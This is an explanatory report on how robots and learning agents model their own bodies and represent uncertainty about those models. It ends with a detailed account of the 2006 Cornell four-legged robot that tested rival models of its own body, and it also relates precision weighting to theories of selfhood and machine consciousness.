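# Robots and learning agents with uncertain models of their own bodies

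## Robot self-models, uncertainty and precision

A self-model is a system's model of its own body, behaviour or processing. In robotics, it is usually a model of the body. A robot's controller has to work out where the hand will be at certain joint angles, or how the trunk will tip when a leg pushes. Engineers have traditionally programmed this knowledge in manually, but some robots now learn it from their own movements and revise it after damage. In the related field of reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error which actions bring reward, some agents learn to predict their own future states, actions or errors. A learned model can be wrong, and more wrong in some situations than in others, so it matters how a system represents the reliability of what it has learned.

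### Why a robot needs a model of its body

A camera locates a cup in space, while motors take joint angles, and something has to connect the two. Hoffmann (2020), in *Body models in humans, animals, and robots*, describes the standard solution. Engineers describe each link of the body, such as the stretch from elbow to wrist, by four numbers: two lengths and two angles. The controller combines these with the current joint angles and computes the position of the hand, a calculation that roboticists call forward kinematics. For an arm that moves in a flat plane, with an upper arm of length L₁, a forearm of length L₂, a shoulder angle θ₁ and an elbow angle θ₂, it comes to this:

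x = L₁ cos θ₁ + L₂ cos(θ₁ + θ₂)

y = L₁ sin θ₁ + L₂ sin(θ₁ + θ₂)

To reach for something, the controller solves the same equations backwards, from a desired hand position to joint angles. This is harder because an arm with many joints can often reach one point in several ways. In both directions, an error in L₂ causes an equal error in hand position. If the real forearm is six centimetres shorter than the stored value, the hand is six centimetres from its computed position in every posture.

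An industrial arm arrives from the factory with the parameters of its body stored in its controller, and technicians recalibrate it now and then. Humanoids, which are more complex and less accurate, may need recalibration more often. A body that changes in use is a harder problem. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (Nguyen, Raha and colleagues, 2026) lists worn actuators, backlash (slack in a joint), drifting sensors, a new payload and a replaced hand, all of which can alter the body without any signal. The robot also has no outside view of the change, because the sensors that must detect it are part of the same body. The problem is acute for soft robots. Their actuators may last only hours or even minutes of continuous work, as *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials* (Avtges, Ketchum and colleagues, 2026) notes, and workers often build them by hand, so two copies of one design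 differ from the start.

*RoboAda* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) cites a simulated benchmark that randomised physical conditions together with table geometry and camera position. One robot policy's success rate fell from 91.8% to 44.2%. Randomising only the look and layout of the scene lowered success by at most 6 percentage points. The much larger drop in the first case cannot be attributed entirely to the body, because the benchmark did not vary the body alone.

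Even an intact robot can depart from its specification. In *Analytic Robot Self-Model*, Chen and Tan (2026) fitted a model of a real six-joint arm from camera images, joint readings and measurements of a marker on its hand. The learned model predicted the hand's position with a median error of 6.4 mm, against 11.7 mm for the calibrated nominal model, and did better in 13 of 15 configurations. This advantage did not clearly carry over to reaching. On the 12 targets that both models could solve, the arm missed by a median of 6.0 mm with the learned model and 4.8 mm with the nominal one, before any correction from feedback. On an undamaged arm, then, a learned model can compete with a carefully engineered one but does not clearly beat it, and the stronger reason to learn a model is that the engineered one goes out of date.

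### Kinematics, dynamics, and policies with no body model

Chen and Tan's model is a kinematic self-model: it maps joint angles to the position or shape of the body, without representing forces or time. A dynamics model predicts the next state, which might include joint angles, joint speeds and the tilt of the trunk, from the current state and a motor command. A bent link makes both models inaccurate. Strapping a two-kilogram weight to a robot's forearm makes only the dynamics model inaccurate, because the same motor effort now lifts the arm more slowly but no length has changed.

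*Zero-Shot Adaptation to Robot Structural Damage via Natural Language-Informed Kinodynamics Modeling* (2026) treats damage as a change in how forces travel through the chassis or how power travels through the drivetrain. These effects may show only over several time steps, so the paper's dynamics model takes in a window of past states and commands, along with a written description of the damage.

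A dynamics model can be a self-model to a greater or lesser degree, because it may also cover the robot's surroundings. A model of a robot walking on sand, for example, includes the sand as well as the legs, and the training data may never separate the two.

A robot can also adapt without an explicit model of its body. A policy is a rule that turns what a robot senses into what it does, and a damaged robot can search for a working policy without finding out what broke. Avtges and colleagues call this control-adaptation and contrast it with self-modelling. They say it performs very well on well-defined tasks but leaves the robot with no description of its body that it could use for another task, such as sensing the forces on a damaged wrist. Hoffmann gives the octopus as a biological example. It can reach by aiming the base of an arm and sending a bend along it until the suckers touch something,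 and it may never need to represent the arm's length.

The boundary between a policy and a body model is not sharp. Nguyen and colleagues describe SplitAdapter, which leaves a humanoid's trained policy frozen and adds one branch that estimates the mass of a carried object and another that captures mismatch in the robot's own dynamics. With a 6 kg load, heavier than any in training, it completed 93.3% of full tasks, against 60% for an adapter that did not separate the two. The controller is still a policy, but it is guided partly by something much like a small body model.

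### Variance, precision and two kinds of uncertainty

If a camera measures the same forearm a hundred times, the readings will vary. Their variance is the average squared distance from their mean, and the standard deviation is the square root of the variance, so it is in centimetres. Precision is the inverse of variance and expresses how reliable an estimate or a signal is taken to be. A camera with a standard deviation of 4 cm has a variance of 16 and a precision of 1/16. A camera with a standard deviation of 1 cm has a precision of 1, which is sixteen times as high. A robot's beliefs can be described in the same way. If a robot stores its forearm length as 30 cm with a standard deviation of 2 cm, that estimate has a precision of 1/4.

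Prediction error is the sensor reading minus the model's prediction. If the robot predicts 30 cm and the camera measures 24 cm, the error is −6 cm.

*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) compares a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili may be equally unsure of both, but a dictionary settles only the second. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of data, and more experience can reduce it. For example, a robot may not know the length of a newly fitted forearm, but the length is fixed, so measurement will narrow it down. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the process itself, and more data cannot remove it. If an elbow sensor's readings scatter by one degree, the computed position of a wrist 30 cm away scatters by about half a centimetre. A thousand readings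 let the robot estimate the size of that scatter precisely, but they don't reduce the scatter of the next single reading.

Other bodily sources of aleatoric uncertainty include thermal noise in an inertial sensor, an example from *The SLAM Confidence Trap* (2026), and wheel slip, an example from *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images* (2026). The second paper also notes that epistemic uncertainty may vary by location and be higher where the training data cover states and actions poorly. An arm trained only on reaches in front of the robot has little basis for predicting reaches behind it.

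The textbook distinction between reducible and irreducible uncertainty is not strict. Hüllermeier and Waegeman themselves show that apparent noise can vanish when a learner gets an additional input. In a joint with backlash, for instance, scatter that looks random may shrink once the model also receives the direction of the last movement. Young (2026) proves in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* that some epistemic uncertainty remains no matter how much more data of the same kind the learner gets. For example, while a robot arm's elbow stays straight, the hand's position depends only on the sum of the upper arm and forearm lengths, L₁ + L₂, so even a million readings leave the individual lengths unknown, whereas a few readings with the elbow bent determine them. A robot therefore needs the right kind of experience to reduce such uncertainty, which gives it a reason to choose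 its movements carefully.

### A forearm and two cameras

With these quantities in hand, the basic calculation is short. A robot's estimate of its forearm is 30 cm, with a standard deviation of 2 cm. A camera reads 24 cm. If the errors in both are independent and follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, the best combination weights each number by its precision:

new estimate = (p₀ × 30 + p₁ × 24) / (p₀ + p₁)

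Here p₀ is the precision of the old estimate and p₁ that of the camera. The precisions add, so the new standard deviation is 1/√(p₀ + p₁). An equivalent form shows what happens to the prediction error:

new estimate = 30 + w × (24 − 30), with w = p₁ / (p₀ + p₁)

The weight w is the fraction of the prediction error that the robot uses to update its belief. Precision weighting means that each prediction error changes a belief in proportion to the error's precision.

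| Camera's standard deviation | Camera's precision | Weight w | New estimate | New standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 cm | 0.0625 | 0.2 | 28.8 cm | about 1.8 cm |
| 1 cm | 1 | 0.8 | 25.2 cm | about 0.9 cm |

Both rows have the same reading and the same error of 6 cm. The estimate moves by 1.2 cm with the poor camera and by 4.8 cm with the good one. In both cases, the robot's estimate ends up less uncertain than it was before the reading.

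Repeating the measurement separates the two kinds of uncertainty. Each independent reading from the poor camera adds 0.0625 to the precision of the estimate, so after twelve readings the total is 0.25 + 0.75 = 1. The epistemic uncertainty, expressed as a standard deviation, has then fallen to 1 cm, while the camera's own scatter is still 4 cm.

These results depend on having the right value for the camera's precision, which is itself an estimate. If the software assumes a standard deviation of 1 cm when it is actually 4 cm, the robot will revise its length estimate to 25.2 cm, with a standard deviation of 0.9 cm, because of a reading that may be noise. A camera that always reads 6 cm short is worse, because repeated readings make the robot increasingly certain of the wrong length.

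### Rival models, Gaussian processes and explicit posteriors

A model of a robot's whole body may have dozens of unknowns, or millions of network weights, whereas forearm length is a single number. Robots represent uncertainty about these unknowns or weights in roughly three ways.

One approach is to keep several models that all fit the data so far. Where their predictions differ, the data have not settled which is right. Machine learning researchers call several models trained for the same task an ensemble, and use their disagreement to measure epistemic uncertainty. *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (2026) gives formulas, taken from earlier work, for an ensemble whose members each predict a mean and a variance. The combined prediction is a precision-weighted mean. The aleatoric variance is the inverse of the members' average precision,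 and the epistemic variance is the average squared distance of the members' means from the combined one. Suppose three networks predict that a wrist will arrive at 28, 30 and 32 cm, each with a noise variance of 1. The combined prediction is 30 cm, the aleatoric variance is 1 and the epistemic variance is (4 + 0 + 4)/3, or about 2.7. The forearm calculation added precisions, but this formula correctly averages them because three networks trained on the same data are not three independent measurements.

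Disagreement among the members of an ensemble can be a poor measure of uncertainty. Young proves that it can fall to zero while epistemic uncertainty remains, and that in another training regime it reflects only the random values from which training began. The two regimes are idealised, so this does not make ensembles useless, but agreement among the members is weak evidence that they are right. Some ensembles do not represent uncertainty at all. The damage-adaptation method of Avtges and colleagues has one model for each of several kinds of damage and uses least squares to find the weighted combination that best matches the measured forces. The weights combine the models' predictions but do not measure how probable each kind of damage is.

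A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, and its kernel sets how strongly the function's values at any two inputs are correlated. *Uncertainty-aware Planning with Inaccurate Models for Robotized Liquid Handling* (2025) uses one to predict a robot system's next state. For each new input, it gives a mean and a variance, and the variance serves as a proxy for epistemic uncertainty. For example, the function could be the gap between where the hand should be and where it is at each elbow angle, with a standard deviation of 2 cm everywhere before any data. The robot then measures the gap at 30 degrees without error. If the kernel sets the correlation between 30 and 40 degrees at 0.9, the variance at 40 degrees drops from 4 cm² to 4 × (1 − 0.9²) = 0.76 cm², a standard deviation of about 0.9 cm. At 120 degrees, where the correlation is 0.1, the standard deviation stays at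 almost 2 cm. The robot's uncertainty is thus lower near its data, but this estimate is only as good as the kernel's description of the body. A kernel that assumes smoothness, for example, would misrepresent a joint that catches at one particular angle.

The third way is an explicit posterior, the probabilities a system gives to hypotheses after seeing the data. The forearm estimate was a posterior over all possible lengths, but the hypotheses can also be a few separate possibilities. Suppose a robot gives a 90% probability to an intact forearm of 30 cm and 10% to a damaged one of 24 cm. After a reading of 24 cm from the poor camera, Bayes' rule raises the probability of damage to about 25%. After the same reading from the good camera, damage is practically certain. The earlier calculation gave a compromise of 25.2 cm, which neither hypothesis allows, while this one assigns probability only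 to the two possible lengths.

Zhang and colleagues chose explicit hypotheses because a single fitted body "could not express how sure it is". In their system, random noise in execution leaves the probabilities spread out, while a lasting change in the body shifts them within a few rounds of movement.

### What a prediction error leaves open

A robot cannot judge how uncertain its model is from the size of its prediction errors alone. In the forearm example, the expected scatter of the error combines the variance of the estimate before the reading with the variance of the camera. For the poor camera it is √(4 + 16), about 4.5 cm, so an error of 6 cm is unremarkable. For the good camera it is √(4 + 1), about 2.2 cm, so the same error strongly suggests that something is wrong with the arm or with the assumptions. More importantly, the new standard deviation in the table does not depend on the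 reading. If the poor camera had returned exactly 30 cm, with no error, the robot would still have finished with a standard deviation of 1.8 cm. An ordinary Gaussian process with a fixed kernel and fixed noise behaves the same way. For surprising readings to lower its confidence, a system needs something more, such as a noise estimate that it revises as it goes, or rival hypotheses whose weights can change.

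A large prediction error can also have more than one cause. *TRIAGE* (2026) distinguishes a disturbed sensor, which leaves the body's response to commands unchanged, from a changed body whose sensors still read correctly. A dynamics model trained only on clean data will show a higher prediction error in both cases, but the first calls for cleaning up the observation and the second for adjusting control.

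A self-model can have small errors by its own calculations and still move the robot inaccurately. Chen and Tan compared two models of a simulated arm that differed only in where they placed the joint axes. The models produced images of nearly equal quality, and each calculated commands that, by its own equations, would bring the arm within about 0.03 mm of a reaching target. When the simulated arm carried out the commands, it missed by 2.3 mm on average with one model and 7.6 mm with the other.

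For any robot or learning agent that models itself, we can ask what the model covers, how the system represents its uncertainty about the model, and how that uncertainty affects its inferences and actions. We can also ask whether this kind of uncertainty amounts to precision about oneself, in the sense used by accounts of the self that draw on active inference. Active inference is the theory that perception and action both reduce precision-weighted prediction error under one model.

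## What precision has to do with a bodily self

Two theories about people, if both are right, imply that how a system handles uncertainty about its own body bears on whether it has anything like a self. *Empirical perspectives from the self-model theory of subjectivity*, by the philosopher Thomas Metzinger (2008), holds that the experience of being someone arises when a system runs a certain kind of self-model. Active inference describes how a brain might build and correct such a model, and precision, the estimated reliability of a signal, is central to that description. A robot also uses precision when it gives more weight to a good camera than to a poor one, but that is ordinary statistics and not enough to credit it with a self.

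### The self as a model

Metzinger holds that we experience being a self, but that selves do not exist as things. He explains this experience by a model of the whole organism that the brain runs. He calls the conscious part of this model the phenomenal self-model, which is the part that belongs to the brain's single, integrated model of the world. Other parts can guide movement without ever being experienced.

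Phantom limbs illustrate Metzinger's point. The neuropsychologist Vilayanur Ramachandran had a patient, Philip, who felt a paralysed phantom where his left arm had been. Ramachandran placed a mirror in a box so that the reflection of Philip's right hand appeared where the left one would be, and asked him to move both hands together. Philip at once felt the phantom's elbow and wrist move. When he closed his eyes, it froze again. Philip had no left arm, so Metzinger concludes that the self-model moved, and that a new source of visual feedback was enough to move it.

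On this theory, a system has a self only if its self-model is transparent. Without transparency, it could represent its whole body and use that representation for control, but the body would be just one more object it models. A representation is transparent if the system cannot notice that it is a representation, and opaque if it can. Someone holding a book experiences the book and doesn't notice the brain process that represents it. If she discovers that the book is a hallucination, she may still see it, but she now experiences it as something her own mind produces. A dreamer who realises that he is dreaming begins to experience the whole dream world this way.

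According to Metzinger, a conscious self appears when a system can no longer recognise its self-model as a model. The system then takes itself to be in direct contact with what the model depicts. He suggests that the brain activates these representations too quickly for its monitoring processes to catch. There was little evolutionary pressure to change this, since an animal needs to know that a wolf is near but not that a wolf-representation is active in its brain. Nobody can reason their way out of this transparent experience, even by learning about the theory. Metzinger also predicts that if an organism as a whole could recognise its current self-model as a model, the experience of selfhood would disappear.

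Cases like Philip's support the idea that bodily experience follows the state of an internal model. They are much weaker evidence for the claim about transparency, because Philip's self-model stayed transparent throughout. He felt his arm move, with no sense that he was watching a model change.

### A self-model without experience

Metzinger also uses the example of a four-legged robot that Josh Bongard and colleagues at Cornell described in 2006. It works out its own shape from its movements and uses the result to plan a way of walking. He concludes that a system need not be alive to have a self-model, and that the model can be entirely unconscious. In his view, the model supports planning and fast learning, and lets a machine control its body as a whole instead of joint by joint. He also takes the robot as a hint that self-models arose from the need to organise movement, long before language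 or conceptual thought.

The robot proves that a machine can have a self-model, since it has one and uses it to walk. Metzinger also claims that this model is unconscious, but he does not test the robot for awareness. He says that awareness is a second step, and refers to ten further constraints from his earlier work that a conscious system would have to satisfy. Few people would dispute his claim about this robot, but he assumes it rather than showing it with the example.

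If a robot can learn its own body, notice damage and plan around it without experiencing anything, then another robot's ability to do these things well is not evidence that it experiences anything.

### Expected precision

Limanowski and Friston (2018), in *‘Seeing the Dark’*, try to explain transparency and opacity in terms of active inference. They start from a hierarchical model in which higher levels represent slower, more abstract features and send predictions down, while lower levels send precision-weighted prediction errors up. To weight these errors, the brain has to estimate precision at every level. They identify this process with attention, so attending to a signal means giving its errors more weight.

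The robot also has to predict precision itself. In the forearm example, it gave a prediction error a weight of 0.8 with the good camera and 0.2 with the poor one. Suppose that both weights belong to a single camera, the first in daylight and the second in a dim room. A robot that is about to enter the dim room can cut the weight from 0.8 to 0.2 before the first dark image arrives. The standard deviation of 4 cm it relies on is an expected precision, meaning the system's own prediction of how reliable a signal will be. This prediction sets the signal's weight in advance and is not a measurement of the arm or of anything else in the scene.

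In active inference, the brain moves an arm by predicting the sensations the movement would produce, and reflexes make the prediction come true. A prediction about content becomes an action. Limanowski and Friston apply the same reasoning to predictions about precision. When a higher level sends one down, it changes which errors get through from below, so they treat it as an action too, and call it mental action. They say it looks just like the introspective attention that Metzinger uses to separate opaque from transparent states.

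On this account, a representation can become opaque if the system can direct expected precision at the processing behind it. An afterimage, for example, moves with the eyes, which a real object would not do, so a person can look around, notice this, and come to see it as unreal. Limanowski and Friston acknowledge that the account assumes attending inward works in much the same way as attending to a sight or a sound.

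They also set two limits that matter for robots. First, they do not mean the precision of the high-level belief itself. A person can give a hallucination more weight by staring at it, without it seeming any more or less a product of the mind. Similarly, a robot could store and correctly update a precision for its estimate of its forearm without predicting how reliable its camera will be. Second, adjusting precision locally is not mental action. The eye adapts to the brightness of a scene and the visual system rescales contrast, both without instruction from a higher level. A filter that raises its noise estimate after a run of scattered readings does something similar. The robot at the door of the dim room is closer to what they have in mind, because it sets the weight based on a belief about its situation.

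Limanowski and Friston tie consciousness to the "thickness" of a system's planning, which is how far into the past and future it can project its own course of action. They think the general mechanism of expected precision also serves unconscious inference, so having it does not make a system conscious.

### Why beliefs about one's own action stay transparent

Limanowski and Friston think one group of beliefs, those about what one is doing, can never become opaque. In active inference, unlike in robotics, a policy is a possible course of action, and the system chooses among policies by predicting what each would bring about. Each policy already includes an expectation of how precisely its consequences will follow, so deciding to look left also commits a person to some degree of confidence in what they will see.

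If the system also tried to assign a precision to its policy, it would need a second policy, because assigning precision is itself an action. That policy would need another, without end. Limanowski and Friston conclude that beliefs about action cause introspective attention and cannot be its objects. A person who doubts what they see as a result of acting therefore cannot doubt, in the same way, the belief that they are acting.

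Limanowski and Friston use the example of a saccade, a rapid eye movement. During a saccade, the image sweeps across the retina, yet nobody sees the world blur, because the brain gives less weight to the prediction errors this motion produces. A person can't choose to make a saccade and also see the blur, because choosing the movement includes reducing that weight, and this can't be reversed until the next action. Limanowski and Friston identify this unavoidable weighting with minimal selfhood, the most basic sense of being an agent. It also fits Metzinger's theory, in which the self has to be transparent.

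The regress argument is persuasive that no system can assess all of itself at once, because the part doing the assessing goes unassessed at that moment. It seems less certain that the unassessed part must always be the belief about the current action. An engineer could add a module that rates a robot's policies and leave that module unrated, which would stop the regress at the module instead.

### Turning down evidence about oneself

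According to active inference, the brain also has to lower precision to move the body. While an arm is still, accurate signals from its joints contradict the prediction that should set it moving, so the brain briefly gives those signals less weight. As a simplified illustration, suppose the elbow is at 30 degrees and the brain predicts 60. If the prediction has a precision of 1 and the joint sense a precision of 4, the weighted average is 36 degrees, which leaves little predicted movement for the reflexes to carry out. If the brain lowers the precision of the joint sense to 0.25, the average becomes 54 degrees and the arm can move.

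The same idea could explain the rubber-hand illusion. An experimenter hides a subject's hand, puts a rubber hand in view and strokes both at the same time. The subject begins to feel the strokes in the rubber hand and, when asked to point to the hidden hand, reaches towards the rubber one. Metzinger also discusses this result. Vision and joint sense give different locations for the hand. The brain expects vision to be more precise, so it gives vision more weight.

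Some people report losing their sense of self completely, for example under psychedelic drugs or in psychosis. One hypothesis within active inference is that the brain lowers the expected precision of evidence about itself much more widely, and for longer, than a movement requires. These people can usually still direct some of their behaviour, which requires a self-model according to active inference. The hypothesis is speculative and relies on reports given afterwards. If it is correct, a person can have a self-model that controls action without the usual experience of a self, which makes it even harder to infer experience from a robot's competence.

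### The inside of the body

Everything so far concerns limbs and eyes. Anil Seth and Manos Tsakiris argued in 2018 that the self also rests on regulating the body's internal state. The brain has to keep quantities such as temperature and blood chemistry within bounds, and on this view its predictions about them are the root of selfhood. Perceiving these internal states is called interoception. This view fits active inference well. *On the Minimal Theory of Consciousness Implicit in Active Inference* (Whyte, Corcoran and colleagues, 2024) starts from the fact that an organism has to stay within the narrow range of states in which it can exist.

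Metzinger had proposed something similar on other grounds. He argued that the self-model is the stable centre of experience because it alone, of all the models in the brain, has a permanent source of input from within the body. In his account, this input comes from the sense of balance, a background feeling of the body's layout, signals from the gut and blood vessels, and the regulation of the body's chemistry by the brain stem and hypothalamus.

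Metzinger finds some support in the case of AZ, a woman who was born without forearms and legs and has felt phantom ones for as long as she can remember. When she rated their vividness on a scale from 0 to 6, they felt less real to her than the parts of her body that exist. Metzinger suggests that the phantoms lack the constant stream of signals that real limbs supply. He offers this interpretation tentatively, and it rests on one case.

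Robots have rough equivalents of these internal states, such as battery charge and motor temperature. To meet the interoceptive demand, a robot would have to predict such states and let those predictions shape the rest of what it does, and its continued existence would have to depend on them. A switch that cuts out an overheating motor would hardly be enough. A kinematic self-model like Chen and Tan's includes none of this. Anyone who accepts the interoceptive demand can therefore say that uncertainty about the length of a link has nothing to do with selfhood, however well a robot handles it.

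Limanowski and Friston are less strict. They link minimal selfhood to the perspective that comes from acting, and consider the link especially plausible when that perspective includes predictions about the body and its internal state. Their view allows for a more limited kind of bodily self in an agent with no internal bodily state to regulate.

### Embodiment as an indicator, and the dispute about machines

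Butlin, Long and colleagues (2023) require even less in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*. They used scientific theories of consciousness to compile a list of properties to look for in AI systems. One of these is embodiment, which a system has if it models how its outputs affect its inputs and uses that model in perception or control.

*From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) has a more demanding version. A system's actions must regularly change what it senses, and the system must have learned that structure, anticipate how its actions will change its input, and register surprise when an expected change doesn't happen. It should also tell things apart by practical knowledge of how they behave when it interacts with them.

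The Cornell robot seems to meet the 2023 indicator: it models how motor commands change its sensor readings and uses that model to plan its walking. It also meets part of the stricter version, because unexpected readings make it start modelling again. Since Metzinger takes this robot to be unconscious, meeting the indicator can add at most a little support to a case for consciousness that rests mainly on other evidence. Butlin and colleagues likewise use their indicators together rather than treating any one as a test.

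Researchers disagree about whether any machine could complete such a case. Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, doubts that computation is sufficient for consciousness, and argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes a related argument about robotics, that engineers often treat the body as an outside constraint on a controller, with separate modules for perception, planning and control, when they should treat it as part of what makes up cognition. Functionalists reply to Seth that consciousness depends on organisation rather than material, so a robot that carried out the right processes would be conscious whether or not it was alive. Butlin and colleagues adopt computational functionalism only as a working hypothesis.

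Others think conscious AI is more likely. Eric Schwitzgebel's *AI and Consciousness* reports that in 2023 Chalmers gave about a 25% chance of conscious AI within a decade. It adds that integrated information theory may be even more liberal, since on that theory some current AI systems may already be slightly conscious. A sceptic can answer that such estimates are only as good as the theories behind them, and Seth rejects the assumption about computation that many of them share. The 25% estimate is also for AI in general and does not depend on robots with uncertain body models.

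Working within active inference, Whyte and colleagues propose that a belief is conscious if it is stable and precise enough to inform a choice among alternative courses of action, including what to report. They regard this condition as necessary and sufficient in humans and in animals with similar brains. They remain agnostic about systems very different from us, and say explicitly that a creature could be governed by active inference and not be conscious. So knowing that a robot runs on active inference would not settle whether it is conscious.

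### Four questions for a robot or learning agent

Consciousness can be left open while one looks at the machinery that these theories describe. Four questions bring out how much of it a given system has:

1. Is the thing modelled the system's own body or behaviour?
2. Does the system represent its uncertainty about the model?
3. Does that uncertainty change what the system infers or does?
4. Does the system predict its own precision?

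A system qualifies only if its uncertain model includes its own body, which excludes systems that are uncertain only about the world. Simulated systems can qualify. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) counts a simulated system as embodied if it senses and acts on an environment in a continuing loop and keeps its identity over time, and notes that such a system may develop internal models of itself. Models that blend the body with its surroundings, such as a model of a robot walking on sand, are harder to classify.

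A system can have several models of its body without representing uncertainty, as with the damage-adaptation method of Avtges and colleagues. A robot could also represent uncertainty without using it, for example by computing a variance for every predicted hand position, writing it to a log file and moving exactly as it would have moved otherwise. In active inference, precision is always used, because it is defined as the weight given to an error.

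The question of whether an agent predicts its own precision comes from Limanowski and Friston, and it is the hardest to answer with a yes. Whyte and colleagues describe a simulated agent that does. It listens to a series of tones with an occasional odd one, and drifts between a focused and a distracted state. A higher level of its model tracks which state it is in and can steer it back to focus, and a third level controls how precisely it registers its own state. With the third level set low, the agent stayed distracted for longer and noticed its distraction only when an odd tone sounded. Whyte and colleagues treat models like this as a way to clarify concepts, not as evidence about real minds. The agent predicts its own precision in the sense required, but it has no limbs or shape to be uncertain about. A robot with a careful posterior over its leg lengths may have that uncertainty about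 its body without predicting its own precision.

There is no established term for precision that a system assigns to predictions about its own body and that governs its inference and action, so this report uses "embodied self-precision" as a working name. A system has it if the answers to questions 1 to 3 are yes and the thing it models is a body. If the system also predicts its own precision, it comes closer to what Limanowski and Friston describe. The term refers to a kind of mechanism and implies nothing about experience.

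### The argument from opacity

A robot that handles uncertainty about its body well might be further from minimal selfhood than one that has a single body model and never tests it. On Metzinger's theory, selfhood requires a self-model that the system cannot recognise as a model. A robot that holds several rival models of its body, and moves to find out which is right, treats each of them as something that could be false, so these models seem to be opaque. Limanowski and Friston similarly describe opacity as valuable because it lets us work with representations that we know may be wrong.

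As it stands, the argument does not apply to an unconscious robot. Metzinger says unconscious states are neither transparent nor opaque, because the distinction concerns how things appear in experience. He reports the Cornell robot's uncertainty about which of its candidate models is correct, but does not call any of them opaque. The argument can show at most what would follow if such a robot were conscious.

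Being uncertain about one's body is different from noticing that one has a model of it. When a robot weighs the hypothesis that its forearm is intact against the hypothesis that it is damaged, both hypotheses are about an arm. Neither includes the information that it is a data structure in a controller, and a state is transparent when it lacks that information. According to active inference, the human brain also constantly weighs signals about where the hand is, while the person simply feels a hand. The rubber-hand illusion would hardly work if weighing the evidence were enough to make the hand feel like a hypothesis.

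People also tolerate some opacity in their self-models. Limanowski and Friston say that a person can easily step back from a conception of their social self and revise it. They think doing this with the bodily foundations of the self is much harder, and that the results could range from pathological experience to losing the self altogether. Metzinger speculates that human culture began because people could have an opaque self-model, meaning they could consciously represent themselves as representing. His prediction that selfhood would disappear applies to an organism that recognizes its whole self-model as a model, and a robot that is uncertain about one leg is far from doing that.

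The robot's rival models make different predictions about what a motor command will do to its body, but they all rest on the untested assumption that the robot issued the command. Without this assumption, the robot could not compare their predictions. Limanowski and Friston locate the part of the self that cannot become opaque in beliefs about what one is doing. The robot's assumption is only roughly similar, because no model in the robot represents the command as the robot's own. The command is just an input to a calculation, and it is doubtful whether that counts as a belief about action.

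## The four-legged robot that tested rival models of its own body

In 2006, Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson described in *Science* the Cornell robot that Metzinger used as an example. The robot inferred its shape from how its trunk tilted when it moved. It kept 15 candidate models of its body at once and chose movements that would tell them apart, which makes it an early and unusually clear case of a machine using its uncertainty about its body.

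### The machine and its candidate bodies

The robot has a square trunk with a leg on each side. Each leg has an upper and a lower part, and the robot has eight motorised joints in total. Eight sensors measure the joint angles and two measure the tilt of the trunk. The joint sensors only confirmed that the motors had reached the commanded angles, so the robot learned about its shape entirely from the tilt sensors. *Automated Synthesis of Body Schema using Multiple Sensor Modalities* (Bongard, Zykov and Lipson, 2006), an earlier paper on the same machine, gives the trunk as 14 cm wide and each leg as 22 cm long.

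A tilt reading does not give leg length directly, so the software tests candidate bodies in a simulator. It puts each candidate through the same movement as the real robot and compares the resulting tilts. In the earlier paper, a candidate is a table with one row for each of the eight parts. Each row lists the part it attaches to, the side it attaches on (four options), the way its hinge turns (six options) and its length. Part one can attach only to the trunk, part two to the trunk or part one, and so on, which allows 8! = 40,320 patterns of attachment. Multiplying by the options for sides and hinges, 4⁸ × 6⁸, gives about 4 × 10¹⁵ possible tables, not counting differences in length.

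There are too many possible body models for a computer to try them all, so a genetic algorithm searches among them. It keeps a population of candidate models, scores each by how much its simulated sensor readings differ from the real ones, and replaces poor candidates with altered copies of better ones. Bongard and colleagues scored each candidate by its worst error on any pose so far, so a model that matched eight poses but failed on the ninth scored badly.

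### Choosing the movement on which the candidates disagree

The robot begins with a random movement and records its tilt. The software fits 15 candidate models of the robot's body to that record, then searches for the movement on which their predictions differ most. The robot performs that movement, the software refits the models to all the data so far, and the cycle repeats until the robot has made 16 movements.

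This invented example has three candidate models of the robot's body. Body A has four full-length legs, body B has a short left leg and body C has a short right leg. The numbers are predicted sideways tilts in degrees, with leftward tilt positive.

| Movement | Body A | Body B | Body C | Variance of the predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold all legs up and rest on the belly | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
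| Push down with the left leg only | −14 | −8 | −14 | 8 |
| Push down with the left and right legs together | 0 | 12 | −12 | 96 |

Folding the legs up would teach the robot nothing. Pushing with the left leg tilts the trunk the most on average, but the predictions for bodies A and C are the same, so this action cannot distinguish between them. Pushing with both legs distinguishes all three. If the trunk then tips 11 degrees to the left, the prediction for body B is off by 1 degree, for body A by 11 and for body C by 23. Bongard described this step to Scientific American as "a rough analogue of natural selection", in which the fitter self-models spread and the less fit die off.

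As in other ensembles, disagreement among the candidate models measures epistemic uncertainty. But each candidate predicts a single tilt with no variance, so the method has no separate estimate of noise. If a movement leaves the body balanced on an edge, two nearly identical simulated bodies may tip in opposite directions, and the robot would then use one of its 16 movements on a test that reveals little about its shape.

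Koos, Cully and Mouret (2013), in *Fast Damage Recovery in Robotics with the T-Resilience Algorithm*, tried the same algorithm on a six-legged robot. They write that in the Cornell experiment the software chose from 36 possible movements and an external camera recorded the trunk's orientation, whereas the Cornell team lists tilt sensors on the robot. In the earlier paper, the tilt sensor was external and people took the readings by hand, so the robot may have relied more on outside help at some stages of the work than at others.

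### What the chosen movements achieved

The Cornell team compared this method with two others that used random movements. One made all 16 movements before fitting any candidates. The other refitted the candidates after every movement, as the full method does, but picked the next movement at random. The team ran each method 30 times before damage and 30 times after, with a similar amount of computing. Before damage, a run counted as a success if its best candidate had the correct topology, meaning the right parts joined in the right places.

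| | Random movements, fitted at the end | Random movements, refitted each time | Movements chosen by disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct topology, out of 30 runs | 7 | 8 | 13 |
| Mean model error before damage | 9.62 cm | 9.70 cm | 7.31 cm |
| Mean error in the damaged leg's length | 5.60 cm | 4.55 cm | 2.17 cm |
| Standard deviation of that error | 2.98 cm | 3.22 cm | 0.55 cm |

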